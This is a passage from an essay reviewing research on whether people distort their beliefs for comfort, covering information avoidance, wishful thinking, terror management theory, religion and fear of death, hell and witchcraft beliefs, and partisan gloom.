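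### Choosing not to know

People can also protect a hope by avoiding information that might threaten it. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017), in *Information Avoidance*, count someone as actively avoiding information only if she knows it exists and would avoid it even if it were free. This excludes someone who skips a test because it's expensive or because she has never heard of it.

Ananda Ganguly and Joshua Tasoff offered people tests for two incurable herpes viruses. About 5% gave up $10 to avoid learning whether they had the first virus, and 16% did so for the second, which is sexually transmitted and which most people considered more serious. This fits the third prediction, that bias grows under threat. But 84% weren't willing to pay $10 to avoid learning whether they had the second virus.

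Some people avoid unpleasant information even when it would add nothing to what they know. When the stock market is up, investors are more likely to check their accounts several times over a weekend, even though the market is closed and the figures can't have changed. They are less likely to do this after the market falls. Golman and colleagues suggest that investors enjoy looking at gains and dislike looking at losses. In an older experiment, smokers and non-smokers listened to speeches through static, which they could clear by pressing a button. Smokers cleared it more eagerly when the speaker denied that smoking causes cancer, and non-smokers when the speaker said that it does.

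If people avoid tests to protect their hopes, they should be most reluctant to take tests that give a certain answer about an untreatable disease. Oster and colleagues cite studies in which about 60% of people with a family history of breast or ovarian cancer took a genetic test, as did about 40% of those with a family history of colon cancer, but fewer than 10% of people at risk of Huntington's. Unlike the Huntington's test, the cancer tests only reveal a higher risk, which doctors can do something about. The comparison fits the comfort hypothesis, but people also have less practical reason to take a test when no treatment will follow.

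People have other reasons for avoiding news:

- They may want to avoid an obligation. Someone who stays out of poor neighbourhoods doesn't have to feel guilty about not giving to charity, and a man who suspects his partner of an affair may not want to feel that he has to leave her.
- Ignorance can help them perform. A nervous student may do worse in an exam after a bad result on a practice test.
- Ignorance can prevent rash decisions, as when investors who don't look at their losses avoid selling in a panic.
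- Ignorance can give them an advantage over other people. Negotiators who avoid seeing the weaknesses of their own case may get a better deal.

Fear is sometimes part of these reasons, but the person isn't always trying to avoid it. The nervous student, for example, wants to pass. People can also easily overestimate how often fear is the main reason. In a survey of people at high risk of HIV, 18% of those who had taken a test never came back for the result. Only 23% of these said fear was the reason, or about 4% of everyone who took the test. Others may have been afraid without admitting it.

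Some people learn bad news and later forget or distort it. The usual example is patients who misremembered bad cholesterol results, though they may just have forgotten the results and guessed. To rule this out, researchers would need to test whether people forget bad news more often than good news, not just whether their guesses are too optimistic.

Bénabou (2017) describes a study of this kind in his lectures *Croyances Individuelles*. David Huffman and colleagues asked 239 shop managers to recall how they had ranked in a recent company contest, and paid them for accuracy. About 68% remembered a better rank than they had achieved. Managers were also more likely to forget their rank after a bad quarter, even after accounting for their past ability. That is hard to explain as ordinary guessing. But a low rank threatens a manager's pride more than it frightens him, so this is only indirect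 evidence about the cholesterol patients.

### Does hope work as well as fear?

Wishful thinking should also make people expect good things, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The psychologists Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu called the effect "elusive" in 1995. In a 2007 meta-analysis, Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl found that people tended to predict the outcome they wanted. But they didn't find that wanting an outcome made people more confident in it or led them to give it a higher probability.

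The difference matters because people can predict an outcome without believing it is more likely. Someone guessing how a fair coin will land is equally likely to be right whichever side she names, so she can name the side she has bet on while knowing that its chance is 50%. To support the comfort hypothesis, she would have to believe that the chance is higher.

Results from economics are also mixed. Bénabou describes an experiment in which Guy Mayraz showed 145 people charts of past wheat prices and paid them to predict a later price. He randomly made some of them farmers, who would earn more if the price was high, and others bakers, who would earn more if it was low. Farmers predicted higher prices than bakers. But Samir Huseynov and colleagues found the opposite in a similar experiment. Alexander Coutts found wishful thinking in one of three tasks, and Kai Barron found none when people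 could win money.

Engelmann and colleagues' fifth experiment may explain the disagreement. They gave 600 people the same tilted patterns with the same possible earnings, but described the money in two ways. Half started with £16 and lost 50p whenever a bad pattern appeared, and half started with nothing and gained 50p whenever a good one did. The first group was biased towards the safe pattern by about 14 points, while the second was biased towards the pattern that would earn them nothing by about 5 points.

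Engelmann and colleagues think some people in the second group were hedging by saying they saw the bad pattern, so that if they were right they might at least win the accuracy bonus. People who described themselves as risk-seeking, who have less reason to hedge, showed little or no pessimism. But even without hedging, the chance of a gain did not appear to make people optimistic.

This suggests that people distort their beliefs far more to escape a threat than to enjoy a hope. That fits the phrase "can't handle the truth" well, but it doesn't fit Brunnermeier and Parker's model as a general account. In their model, the prospect of gaining a pound is as pleasant as the prospect of keeping one, so people should be overly optimistic about both.

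### The dispute over good and bad news

In 2011, the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and colleagues asked people to estimate their chance of suffering each of 80 misfortunes, such as cancer or an accident. The researchers then told participants how common each one was among people like them and asked again. Participants changed their estimates more when the news was better than they had expected than when it was worse, which might be one way people stay optimistic.

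Punit Shah, Adam Harris and colleagues objected in 2016 that people who reason correctly could produce this pattern. Suppose a non-smoker thinks the average person has a 10% chance of getting a disease and that her own chance is half that, 5%. She then learns that the average is really 7%. Because this is above her estimate for herself, the researchers they were criticizing would count it as bad news and expect her to raise her estimate. But it is lower than the average she had assumed, so she should lower her own estimate to 3.5%, half the new average. She would seem to ignore bad news even though she had used the information correctly.

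The same thing can happen in reverse to someone who thinks her risk is unusually high. But most people think their own risk is below average, so the errors don't cancel out. Many of them may be right, just as nine of the ten drivers in the earlier example were better than average.

Neil Garrett and Sharot replied to the first criticism in 2017, arguing that the bias survived three further tests. Jason Burton, Harris, Shah and Ulrike Hahn later tested neutral events and found the same lopsided pattern. Nobody has a reason to be optimistic about a neutral event, so the method itself must be able to create the appearance of optimism. Even if the bias did survive Garrett and Sharot's tests, this method can't show how much of it comes from wishful thinking.

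Studies of people's opinions of themselves provide some better evidence. David Eil and Justin Rao ranked people on intelligence or attractiveness and then told them whether they ranked above or below another randomly chosen person. The correct response to this information is easy to calculate. People responded about correctly to good news and too little to bad news, but this difference disappeared when they were ranked by a random number on a card instead of a trait that mattered to them. Some of the people who expected to do badly also paid not to learn their final rank. Later studies have had mixed results.

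### Bracing for bad news

People also become pessimistic just when the comfort hypothesis might lead us to expect the most optimism. In 1996, James Shepperd and colleagues reported that students were optimistic about an exam score a month before the exam but pessimistic just before they got the result. Knowing how the exam had gone would explain why they became more realistic, but not why they guessed too low.

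The usual explanation is that they were bracing themselves, because a bad result hurts less if you expect it. We can add this to the simplified model, in which hope gives a person a pleasure of a·q and a false belief costs her c(q − p)². Suppose that failing also brings a disappointment of d·q, which is greater the more confident she was. She fails with probability 1 − p, so her payoff is:

a·q − c(q − p)² − d(1 − p)q

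Her best belief is now:

q* = p + (a − d(1 − p))/(2c)

For the woman whose chance of passing is 0.6, with a = 0.2, c = 0.5 and d = 0.25, the best belief is 0.7, which is still optimistic. As the result gets closer, she has less time left to enjoy her hope, so a falls. When a is almost zero, she can still be disappointed, and her best belief falls to about 0.5, which is too pessimistic.

On this explanation, a pessimistic belief can protect someone's feelings, so pessimism is consistent with the idea that people manage their beliefs for comfort. But the hypothesis then no longer predicts that biased beliefs are rosier than the truth. A defender would have to say beforehand when people will hope and when they will brace for bad news, perhaps based on how much time is left before they find out.

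That explanation doesn't work for the shocks, however, because people expected those within eight seconds and were still optimistic. Engelmann and colleagues considered bracing and concluded that wishful thinking was the stronger motive in their experiments. They did find some sign of bracing in individuals. Among people who found the instructions easy to follow, those who said they usually expect the worst showed less wishful thinking.

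### People who approve of comforting beliefs

In the shock and money experiments, most people leaned towards the safe pattern, but some leaned towards the dangerous one. Engelmann and colleagues found that people's bias in one half of the rounds correlated at about .5 with their bias in the other half, so wishful thinking seems to be partly a personal trait.

In his psychology dissertation, *Believe What You Will*, Jettinghoff (2025) suggests that whether people believe what spares them fear may depend on what they think beliefs are for. He asked people how far their factual beliefs should depend on evidence, morality, loyalty to their group and how the beliefs make them feel. They fell into three groups. Those he called empiricists mostly approved only of evidence, while moralists also approved of moral reasons. Indiscriminates approved of emotional reasons about as much as evidence, and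 were more open to group loyalty as a reason than the other two groups.

In two experiments with about 1,260 people each, he gave participants a test of emotional or analytic intelligence. He then told them, falsely, that they had scored well above or well below what they had expected, and asked how useful the skill was. On average, people rated the skill as less useful after a bad score than after a good one. But only the indiscriminates showed this bias clearly. The empiricists and moralists rated the skill about the same whatever their score.

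In these experiments, the people who bent their beliefs to feel better were the ones who saw nothing wrong with doing so. This is a problem for the usual view, which Kunda shared, that people want to be objective and so must hide their bias from themselves. It also suggests that many people can accept an unwelcome result about themselves without needing to explain it away.

The evidence isn't strong enough to settle the matter. The bias was small. In the second experiment, the difference between the indiscriminates and the moralists could have been due to chance, and people answered the questions about belief after receiving their scores, which may have influenced their answers. The empiricists also showed bias in another pair of experiments, where they accepted an anecdote as evidence more readily when they had a moral reason to want its conclusion.

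Jettinghoff also tested people's pride, not their fear. An empiricist who calmly accepts a poor puzzle score might still see a safe pattern when expecting a painful shock. A study could test this by asking people what they think beliefs should depend on and, a few weeks later, having them judge patterns under threat of shock.

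## Does religious belief exist to console?

If people distort their beliefs to escape fear, they should do it most when they think about death. Nobody can avoid dying, and the simplified model predicts the most bias where mistakes do little harm, as with beliefs about the afterlife.

People explained religion by fear long before Freud. Jong, Ross and colleagues, in *The religious correlates of death anxiety*, begin their history of the idea with the Roman writer Petronius, who wrote that fear first made gods in the world. David Hume thought the terror of death helped lead our ancestors to religion, and Ludwig Feuerbach thought there would be no religion if people lived for ever. The anthropologist Bronislaw Malinowski considered death the most important source of religion.

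In its strongest form, the theory covers loss and hardship as well as death. A widow can look forward to seeing her husband again, and a farmer can believe that God had a reason for ruining his crop. These beliefs are hard to disprove, so people can hold them without ignoring much evidence. The philosopher Adrian Bardon suggests in *The Truth About Denial* that belief in a benevolent higher power may comfort people enough to endure loss, though he adds that it may also strengthen their ties to a group.

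If religious belief exists to console, fear must draw people to religion or keep them there, and religion must reduce that fear. Evidence that religion calms people isn't enough by itself, because people can take comfort in a belief they hold for other reasons. Someone can be pleased by a forecast of sun, for example, but believe it because they trust the forecaster.

### Are religious people happier?

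Religious people usually say they are happier than others, but researchers can analyse a survey in many defensible ways and get different answers. In *A many-analysts approach to the relation between religiosity and well-being*, Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2022) therefore gave 120 teams the same data on 10,535 people in 24 countries. Each team planned its analysis before running it, and the teams chose quite different questions to represent religiosity and wellbeing. All but three teams found that more religious people reported greater wellbeing.

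The median effect was 0.12, so someone one standard deviation more religious than average reported about an eighth of a standard deviation more wellbeing. The link is small, but it doesn't depend on one team's choices.

The teams also tested whether the link depends on how normal and desirable people think religion is in their country. In 65% of the analyses, the link was stronger where people valued religion more, and the median difference was 0.039. Taking both medians at face value, the link would be about 0.16 in a country where people value religion one standard deviation more than average, and about 0.08 where they value it one standard deviation less. Ed Diener and colleagues, cited in *The Emotional Toll of Hell* (Shariff and Aknin, 2014), found a sharper difference, with religiosity linked to wellbeing only in places where most people were religious.

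The social account predicts this. Churchgoing brings friends and a good reputation among other churchgoers, but may seem odd among atheists. If the main benefit were the promise of heaven, that promise should console a lonely believer at least as well as a popular one. A defender of the comfort hypothesis can reply that it's easier to feel certain of heaven when everyone around you is certain too. That seems plausible, but it means that the consolation depends on other people.

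Shariff and Aknin also found that people had better day-to-day moods in countries where they attended religious services more often, after allowing for wealth, inequality and political stability. The share of people who believed in God made almost no difference. This suggests that meeting other people matters more than belief, although people who go to church every week probably also think about God more often.

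However, some beliefs seem to matter. Studies reviewed in *The Relationship Between Religious/Spiritual Beliefs and Subjective Well-Being* link belief in an afterlife with greater life satisfaction. In one of them, a secure sense of closeness to God accounted for about 4% of the differences in people's psychological health, after controlling for other religious variables. Studies that followed people over time gave mixed results on whether this closeness makes them more satisfied with life. Perhaps contented people find it easier to feel that God is looking after them.

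### Terror management theory

Terror management theory is the most developed theory of how beliefs protect people from fear, and it concerns much more than religion. Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon proposed it in 1986, drawing on Becker's *The Denial of Death*. They started from the fact that humans want to survive, as other animals do, but also know that they will die. In their view, this knowledge would cause crippling anxiety without some protection, so people look for a kind of immortality.

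According to terror management theory, people can ease their fear of death by seeking immortality. They can seek it literally, by believing in heaven or reincarnation, or symbolically, by belonging to something that will outlast them. A patriot can think of his country's future, and a scientist of her discoveries. Religion offers both kinds of immortality, which would explain why it is so common. But the theory also implies that almost any worldview can ease the fear of death, so an atheist may get some protection from her atheism.

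If a worldview protects people from the fear of death, reminding them of death should make them defend it more strongly. Psychologists call this prediction the mortality salience hypothesis. In a typical experiment, some people write about how they feel about their own death and what will happen to their body, while others write about something like watching television or having toothache. After a distracting task, the researchers measure how strongly both groups defend their own culture.

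In a well-known 1994 experiment, Greenberg and colleagues had Americans imagine either their own death or watching television, and then showed them one essay in favour of the United States and one against it. The people who had imagined dying more strongly preferred the writer who praised their country. Brian Burke and colleagues reviewed such experiments in 2010 and reported that reminders of death consistently led people to defend their values and favour their own group. But many of the experiments were tiny. The first, in 1989, had only 32 participants, and some later ones had as few as 17.

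*Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) was a much larger attempt to repeat the 1994 experiment. Its organisers wanted to know whether replications work better with advice from the original researchers, not to test the theory, so they looked for a finding that would probably replicate but might require some skill. They recruited 21 American laboratories and more than 2,200 participants. About half of the laboratories designed their own version from the published article, and the rest followed a procedure that several of the theory's researchers had helped to write. Neither group found the effect.

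Overall, people who thought about death differed from people who didn't by 0.07 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.17). An effect that small would be hard to notice even if it were real.

Pyszczynski, Armand Chatard and Gilad Hirschberger replied that the project hadn't followed its own plan, which they read as requiring at least 40 people in each condition at each laboratory. When they left out the laboratories that fell short, they found a significant effect. In *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues then reanalysed the data with and without those laboratories, using Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another.

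| Who is included | People | Which hypothesis fits better |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone, from all 21 laboratories | 2,211 | No effect, by about 10 to 1 |
| Larger laboratories that took expert advice | 699 | No effect, by about 2 to 1 |
| Of these, only white, American-born people | 378 | An effect, by about 1.1 to 1 |
| Of these, only people who identified strongly as American | 225 | An effect, by about 1.3 to 1 |

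The groups in the lower rows are closer to the people the theory's defenders wanted to test, but odds of 1.3 to 1 provide almost no evidence. Hoogeveen and colleagues tried 45 combinations of rules for whom to include, and only two favoured an effect, both by less than 2 to 1. The proponents are right that their preferred analysis doesn't rule out an effect, but it leaves out too many people to show one.

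Another objection, from at least one of the original researchers, was that the laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump, when Americans may have had unusual feelings about essays praising or criticising America. That's a reasonable worry about this experiment. But if the effect disappears whenever politics is heated, it's a poor explanation of religions that have lasted through centuries of wars.

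Researchers have also tested an earlier step in the theory, that these writing tasks bring death to mind at all. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, studied 3,447 people at 22 laboratories in 11 countries. After writing about death or dental pain, some participants filled in missing letters in words such as COFF _ _, which could become "coffee" or "coffin", and others made words from jumbled letters. Those who wrote about death came up with more death-related words than those who wrote about dental pain.

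The effect was stronger immediately afterwards than after a delay, which does not fit the theory well. Its supporters often find that people defend their worldview only after a delay, and they explain this by proposing that people at first suppress thoughts of death, which later return. The commentary *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption* points out that Rife's results show the opposite pattern.

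Opinions of the theory now differ widely. *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025) reviewed at least 643 studies, using several methods to correct for publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than negative ones. The methods gave conflicting results. The reviewers concluded that some of the studies had probably detected a real effect, but that most were too small and many individual effects may be spurious. They advised anyone planning a replication to assume a correlation of .18.

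The psychologist Michael Inzlicht (2025) was much harsher in *Psychologists Have Been Wrong About Death For 40 Years*, where he accused his friend Steven Heine, who had worked on the review, of motivated reasoning. He said he had felt the same temptation. When other researchers attacked his work on ego depletion, the idea that willpower runs out with use, he helped to write a paper that tried every statistical tool and concluded that the effect might still exist. A week after accusing Heine, he published Heine's rebuttal in *The Reports of Terror Management Theory's Death Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* and admitted that he might have got carried away.

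These failures badly damage the claim that people cling to their whole culture because they fear death. They do less damage to the simpler claim that belief in heaven consoles people, because rating essays about America measures neither religion nor comfort. An experiment by Ara Norenzayan and Ian Hansen, which Jong and colleagues describe, comes closer to testing that claim. Christians who had thought about death were more willing to believe in gods from unfamiliar cultures. Believing in those gods would do little to defend a Christian worldview, but it might offer hope of an afterlife. Other researchers dispute the result, though, and the field's record with small experiments is a good reason for caution.

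### Do believers fear death less?

A more direct approach is to ask people how religious they are and how much they fear death. Jong and colleagues combined 100 studies that did this and found an average correlation of −.06, so religious people were very slightly less afraid. A correlation that small means religiosity accounts for less than half of one per cent of the differences in people's fear. Of 202 separate results, 106 showed no significant link, 60 showed that religious people feared death less, and 36 showed that they feared it more.

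Religion might still console people even if the correlation between religious belief and fear is near zero. If frightened people turn to religion and religion calms them, the two effects could roughly cancel out. Similarly, people who take painkillers aren't usually in less pain than people who don't, because people take them when they are in pain.

The theory would then predict that fear of death first rises with religiosity and later falls. Among people with little or no faith, those who are more afraid should be more attracted to religion. Among believers, firmer faith should bring more comfort. The most frightened people should therefore be those in the middle, and this is roughly what researchers have found. Of the 11 studies that tested for such a curve, 10 gave it some support. In a 1974 study of 1,279 Christian men, those who never went to church and those who went at least weekly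 feared death least, while those who went occasionally feared it most.

The evidence on the non-religious side of the curve is limited. On average, only about 13% of the people in each study were non-religious. In a 1981 study that found the curve, only 14 people called themselves anti-religious and nine called themselves extremely religious.

If the curve is real, it supports the comfort hypothesis less than it seems to. If people believed in heaven because they couldn't bear the thought of death without it, committed atheists should be the most frightened of death, but they seem to be among the least. In comments published by the University of Oxford in *Atheists and the highly religious don't fear death as much as everyone*, Jong suggested that atheism may also comfort people, or that people who aren't afraid of death may feel no need for religion. On his second suggestion, some people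 can handle the truth and so have no reason to avoid it, which is compatible with the weak version of the hypothesis, in which fear makes some people religious.

People's reasons for being religious matter more than how religious they are. Psychologists distinguish people with an intrinsic orientation, who treat their religion as the most important thing in their lives, from those with an extrinsic orientation, who use religion for other ends.

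| What the studies measured | Average correlation with fear of death |
|---|---|
| General religiosity | −.05 |
| Religious belief | −.07 |
| Belief in an afterlife | −.06 |
| Religious behaviour | −.08 |
| Intrinsic orientation | −.21 |
| Extrinsic orientation | .27 |

People who use religion for their own ends, which could include comfort, are more afraid of death than other people. We would expect this if fear leads people to religion, but it also suggests that religion hasn't cured their fear. The people who are least afraid treat religion as an end in itself. They may be calm because they believe so firmly, or they may already have been calm and never looked for reassurance.

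A later review, *Death anxiety and religion* (Jong, 2021), concluded that the evidence for any relationship between fear of death and religious belief is weak, and that if fear does motivate religion, it does so "subtly, weakly, and sporadically". Jong also noted that researchers have found surprisingly little evidence that people are anxious about death when their lives aren't in danger. A supporter of terror management theory might reply that people's worldviews protect them from this anxiety. But then people with weak worldviews should be terrified, and the curve suggests only that the half-religious are somewhat more afraid than others.

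### Doctrines that frighten

Most of this evidence concerns how believers feel, but the comfort hypothesis should also explain what they believe. A religion designed to soothe people would presumably contain few horrors. In *Religion Explained*, the anthropologist Pascal Boyer argues that many religions frighten people more than they soothe them.

The Roman poet Lucretius agreed that the dangers of life lead people to believe in gods, but thought that ideas about the gods' anger and judgement after death made people more afraid. In 1939, the anthropologist Alfred Radcliffe-Brown argued that rituals also create worry, because once people believe they must perform a rite in exactly the right way, they start to worry about getting it wrong.

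Hell is the obvious example of a religious belief that isn't comforting. Shariff and Aknin looked at surveys from 63 countries, where on average 68% of people believed in heaven and 56% believed in hell. The more belief in heaven exceeded belief in hell, the more satisfied a country's people tended to be with their lives, even after the researchers controlled for factors such as wealth and unemployment. This doesn't show that believing in hell makes people unhappy, because people in safe and pleasant countries may find it easier to stop believing in it.

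They found the same pattern among individuals, in surveys of 257,597 people who rated their life satisfaction from 1 to 10. Belief in heaven was associated with a rating 0.25 points higher, and belief in hell with a rating 0.28 points lower, after controlling for income, religious attendance and several other factors. The pattern was similar in religions other than Judaism, Christianity and Islam.

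Shariff and Aknin then ran an experiment to test cause and effect. They asked 422 Americans to write 100 to 200 words about heaven, hell or what they had done the day before, and then to rate their emotions from 1 to 5. Average happiness was 3.35 among those who wrote about their day, 3.25 among those who wrote about heaven and 2.91 among those who wrote about hell. The hell group also reported more fear.

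The experiment is weaker evidence about belief than it might seem, because writing about hell also lowered the mood of people with no religion. They didn't believe in hell, so they were probably just reacting to an unpleasant subject, as they might have after writing about a car crash. Writing about heaven didn't cheer anyone up, but most participants presumably had no recent grief for it to relieve.

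Belief in witchcraft is an even harder case for the comfort hypothesis, because it doesn't obviously promise anything pleasant. Gershman (2022), in *Witchcraft beliefs around the world*, used surveys of more than 140,000 people in 95 countries. Over 40% said they believed in the evil eye or that some people could harm others with curses or spells. That amounts to nearly a billion adults, and the share ranged from 9% in Sweden to 90% in Tunisia. Gershman notes that believers may fear both being attacked by a witch and being accused of witchcraft by their neighbours.

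In countries where more people believe in witchcraft, people are less satisfied with their lives. They report more worry, sadness and anger, and feel less in control of their lives. Gershman cautions that these are only correlations. They compare whole countries, so they don't show that the believers are the unhappy ones, and hard lives might lead people to believe in witches. But if people get something from believing that a jealous neighbour can make their child ill, it is probably not reassurance.

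According to *Witchcraft, Envy, and Norm Enforcement in Mauritius*, people there see witchcraft as mostly harmful, but also believe that those who practise it can heal people and bring good fortune. Even so, the billion people who may believe in curses are a much bigger problem for the strong version of the hypothesis than one jealous husband.

The social account can explain frightening beliefs as a way of keeping people in line. Witchcraft beliefs are more common in countries where people can't rely on the courts or the police, and Gershman suggests that fear of curses and accusations makes people conform. Shariff and Aknin cite research showing that, among countries with similar levels of belief in heaven, those with more belief in hell have less crime. But these benefits go to the group, and people don't start believing in hell in order to lower the crime rate. The explanation also needs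 a way for the beliefs to spread, such as parents and priests teaching children about hell to make them behave, or groups with well-behaved members outlasting others.

### Could frightening beliefs still console?

A defender of the comfort hypothesis could say that people accept a frightening doctrine because it comes with a consoling one, and that the two together might be worth having overall. A child who learns about heaven and hell from the same priest can't easily believe him about one and not the other.

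The figures for individuals only weakly support the idea that religious belief exists to console. For someone who believes in both heaven and hell, belief in heaven would add 0.25 points to her satisfaction and belief in hell would subtract 0.28, leaving her about as satisfied as if she believed in neither. Some people do believe in heaven but not hell, which favours the hypothesis. But belief in heaven is only 12 percentage points more common than belief in hell, even though anyone choosing her beliefs for comfort would have an obvious reason to believe in heaven alone.

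Hell may not frighten everyone who believes in it, though. People who are sure they are saved expect only others to go there, and might even enjoy the thought of their enemies in hell. In a 1980 study of 372 people, Michael Leming found that fear of death rose with religiosity among the less religious and fell with it among the more religious. He concluded that religion frightens people with the idea of judgement and relieves that fear only in those confident of their own salvation.

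Researchers could ask believers in hell where they expect to go themselves. If almost all of them expect heaven, the doctrine of hell is much less of a problem for the comfort hypothesis. Shariff and Aknin suggest another test, comparing how many converts gentle and severe sects attract. If people look for comfort in religion, gentle sects should attract more converts wherever people are free to choose.

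A defender could also say that misfortune is easier to bear when people can explain it, even by witchcraft, than when they see it as chance. Gershman calls this the most obvious purpose of witchcraft beliefs through the ages. He checked whether these beliefs are more common in countries that suffer more from natural disasters, drought, disease, civil war or unemployment. Only drought and unemployment showed a consistent link.

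This test is crude because the important question is whether someone who blames a witch feels better than someone who blames bad luck. It isn't obvious that she would, since a witch hates her and may strike again. But she can try to do something about a witch, which fits the theory that people adopt beliefs to regain a sense of control. Researchers could follow farmers in the same district after a drought and compare those who blamed witchcraft with those who blamed the weather. If blaming witchcraft consoles people, the farmers who did so should feel better sooner. Researchers would need to know how anxious everyone was before the drought, since anxious people may be quicker to suspect a witch.

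The most plausible reply is that people become religious for other reasons, and consolation then helps to keep them in the religion. Most believers learn their faith from their families, as Freud accepted. But a woman brought up this way who starts to have doubts may be unable to face giving up the thought of seeing her dead mother again. This version doesn't require people to have a strong fear of death in everyday life, and it is compatible with belief in hell and witches, which people could also learn from their parents.

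The theory that religious belief exists to console predicts who will leave a religion. Among people who grew up in the same church, those who find its teachings most comforting should be the least likely to give them up, and people should be especially unlikely to leave soon after a loved one's death. To test this, researchers would have to ask members how comforting they find the teachings years before anyone leaves, because people who have left may remember their old religion as less comforting than it was. They would also have to record how many of each person's friends belong to the church. Someone who stays for her friends and someone who stays for the promise of heaven may be equally miserable at the thought of leaving, but only the second should still miss her faith if all her friends leave with her.

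## Are political beliefs comforting?

If the model is right, comforting falsehoods should be even easier to find in politics than in religion. Its second prediction is that people are more biased when their errors do them less harm, so voters should be very biased, because their errors do them almost none. Suppose a woman would be £5,000 worse off if the wrong party won, and her vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election. If a false belief leads her to vote for the wrong party, her average loss is £5,000 divided by ten million, or a twentieth of a penny, and nearly any comfort she gets from the belief would outweigh that.

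Williams (2023) reports in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning* that many researchers think bias in favour of one's party can bring emotional, social and even material benefits. The comfort hypothesis concerns the emotional benefits. If these were the main cause of political error, people would presumably think that their neighbours were becoming kinder, that their opponents bore them no grudge and that powerful people meant well. But on each of these subjects, many people hold grimmer beliefs than the evidence supports.

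### Gloomier than the evidence

Most people think morality is declining. *The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) gathered 177 survey questions about moral change, asked of about 220,000 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of the questions, a majority said people had become less moral, and the share who said so stayed about the same for 70 years. In surveys covering 59 other countries, majorities saw decline on 86% of the questions.

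If people were right that morality has declined, their reports of how they and others behave should have got worse over the decades. Mastroianni and Gilbert checked this with 107 questions that pollsters had asked more than four million Americans, repeating each after at least ten years. One asked whether people had let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue in the past year, and another whether others had treated them with respect the day before. The answers hardly changed, and on average the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation in them. People may not report their own behaviour honestly, but players in laboratory games cooperated more in 2017 than in 1956.

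Believing in moral decline doesn't sound comforting, but in each of 40 countries that the Pew Research Center surveyed in 2002 or 2006, most people called it at least a moderately big problem.

Mastroianni and Gilbert explain the belief in moral decline without assuming that people want it to be true. People hear more bad than good about strangers, partly because the news focuses on bad behavior, so the present looks worse than it is. Bad memories also fade faster than good ones, so the past looks better than it was. If this is right, people shouldn't see a decline in periods they can't remember. In one study, participants rated how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave 4.27 to people in 2021, 5.13 to people in the year of their own birth and 5.14 to people twenty years before that. They seemed to think the decline had started around the time they were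 born.

The explanation also implies that people will make an exception for those they know, because they hear plenty of good about them. In another study, participants thought the people in their own lives had become slightly better since 2005. Mastroianni and Gilbert acknowledge that these results don't prove their explanation, since people could have other reasons for thinking well of their friends.

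A defender of the comfort hypothesis could say that forgetting bad events protects people, and that gloom about the present is a side effect. That may be true, but the defender would still have to explain why people don't soften that gloom as well.

People are also too gloomy about what their political opponents think of them. Moore-Berg, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *Exaggerated meta-perceptions predict intergroup hostility between American political partisans*, found that Democrats and Republicans disliked and dehumanised each other about equally, but each side thought the other's prejudice was about twice as strong as it was. Strong liberals and strong conservatives exaggerated most. Ruggeri, Tunte and colleagues, in *The general fault in our fault lines*, found overly negative beliefs about opponents among 10,207 people in 26 countries. Americans overestimate how many of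 their opponents approve of obvious wrongs such as theft and animal abuse, according to Neuroscience News' *Overestimation of Opponents’ Immorality Fuels Political Divide*.

Believing that our opponents hate us could be indirectly comforting, because we needn't feel guilty about disliking them and can blame them when talks fail. Experiments by Lees and Cikara (2019), in *Inaccurate Group Meta-Perceptions Drive Negative Out-Group Attributions in Competitive Contexts*, make this less plausible. Participants read stories in which one American party tried to gain an advantage over the other, for instance by making a governor from the other party disclose their taxes. Some read that the other party had done this to theirs and rated how much they disliked it. Others read that their own party had done it and guessed how much a member of the other party would dislike it. The guesses were much higher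 than the real ratings.

People overestimated hostility about as much when the story involved only an unnamed "Party A" and "Party B", so the error didn't depend on having a particular opponent in mind. They also overestimated how angry members of their own party would be, though by less. When a party in the story gave up an advantage, they guessed the other side's reaction accurately. This looks more like a general expectation that people in competing groups are angry than a belief anyone needs for comfort. Lees and Cikara add that some people may have played down their real reactions, in which case the guesses were more accurate than they seemed.

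In another experiment, Lees and Cikara told some participants how much their opponents really objected. These participants then rated the other side about 4 points less deliberately obstructive on a 100-point scale, and those who had been most wrong changed most. Someone who relied on believing that the other side was obstructive would presumably have resisted the correction. But 4 points is a small change, and a follow-up a week later did not detect it.

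Some of this gloom may come from the news that people choose to read. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed experiments by Upworthy, a website that presented itself as a source of positive news. Upworthy randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story and counted the clicks. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The effect is small, since people clicked on only about 1.39% of the headlines they saw, and one more negative word would raise that to about 1.42%. But it is the opposite of what we would expect if people chose news to protect their peace of mind.

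Words connected with sadness raised the click rate, but words connected with fear lowered it. The fear result favours the comfort hypothesis, since we would expect it if people avoid frightening information. Robertson and colleagues stress that they didn't measure how readers felt, and clicking on a headline isn't the same as believing it. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* reviews other research suggesting that bad news leaves people sadder, angrier and more anxious.

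### Do partisans mean what they say?

People's opinions of the economy depend heavily on who is in power. The week before Donald Trump won the 2016 election, about one in six Republicans told Gallup pollsters that the economy was getting better. The week after, about half did, while Democrats became less confident. The economy can't have changed much in a week, although people could reasonably have expected a new president to change it.

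The comfort hypothesis explains why supporters of the governing party would be cheerful about the economy. It has more trouble explaining why their opponents are gloomy, since they also have jobs and savings and should want to believe that these are safe. A defender could say that opponents enjoy seeing the other side fail, but they may not believe what they tell pollsters in the first place.

In ordinary surveys, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that the budget deficit rose under Bill Clinton, and Democrats were more likely to say that inflation rose under Ronald Reagan. Both in fact fell. In a 2015 study, the political scientist John Bullock and colleagues offered some people small payments for correct answers, and the gap between the parties shrank by more than half. When they also paid people a little for admitting that they didn't know, it shrank by about 80%.

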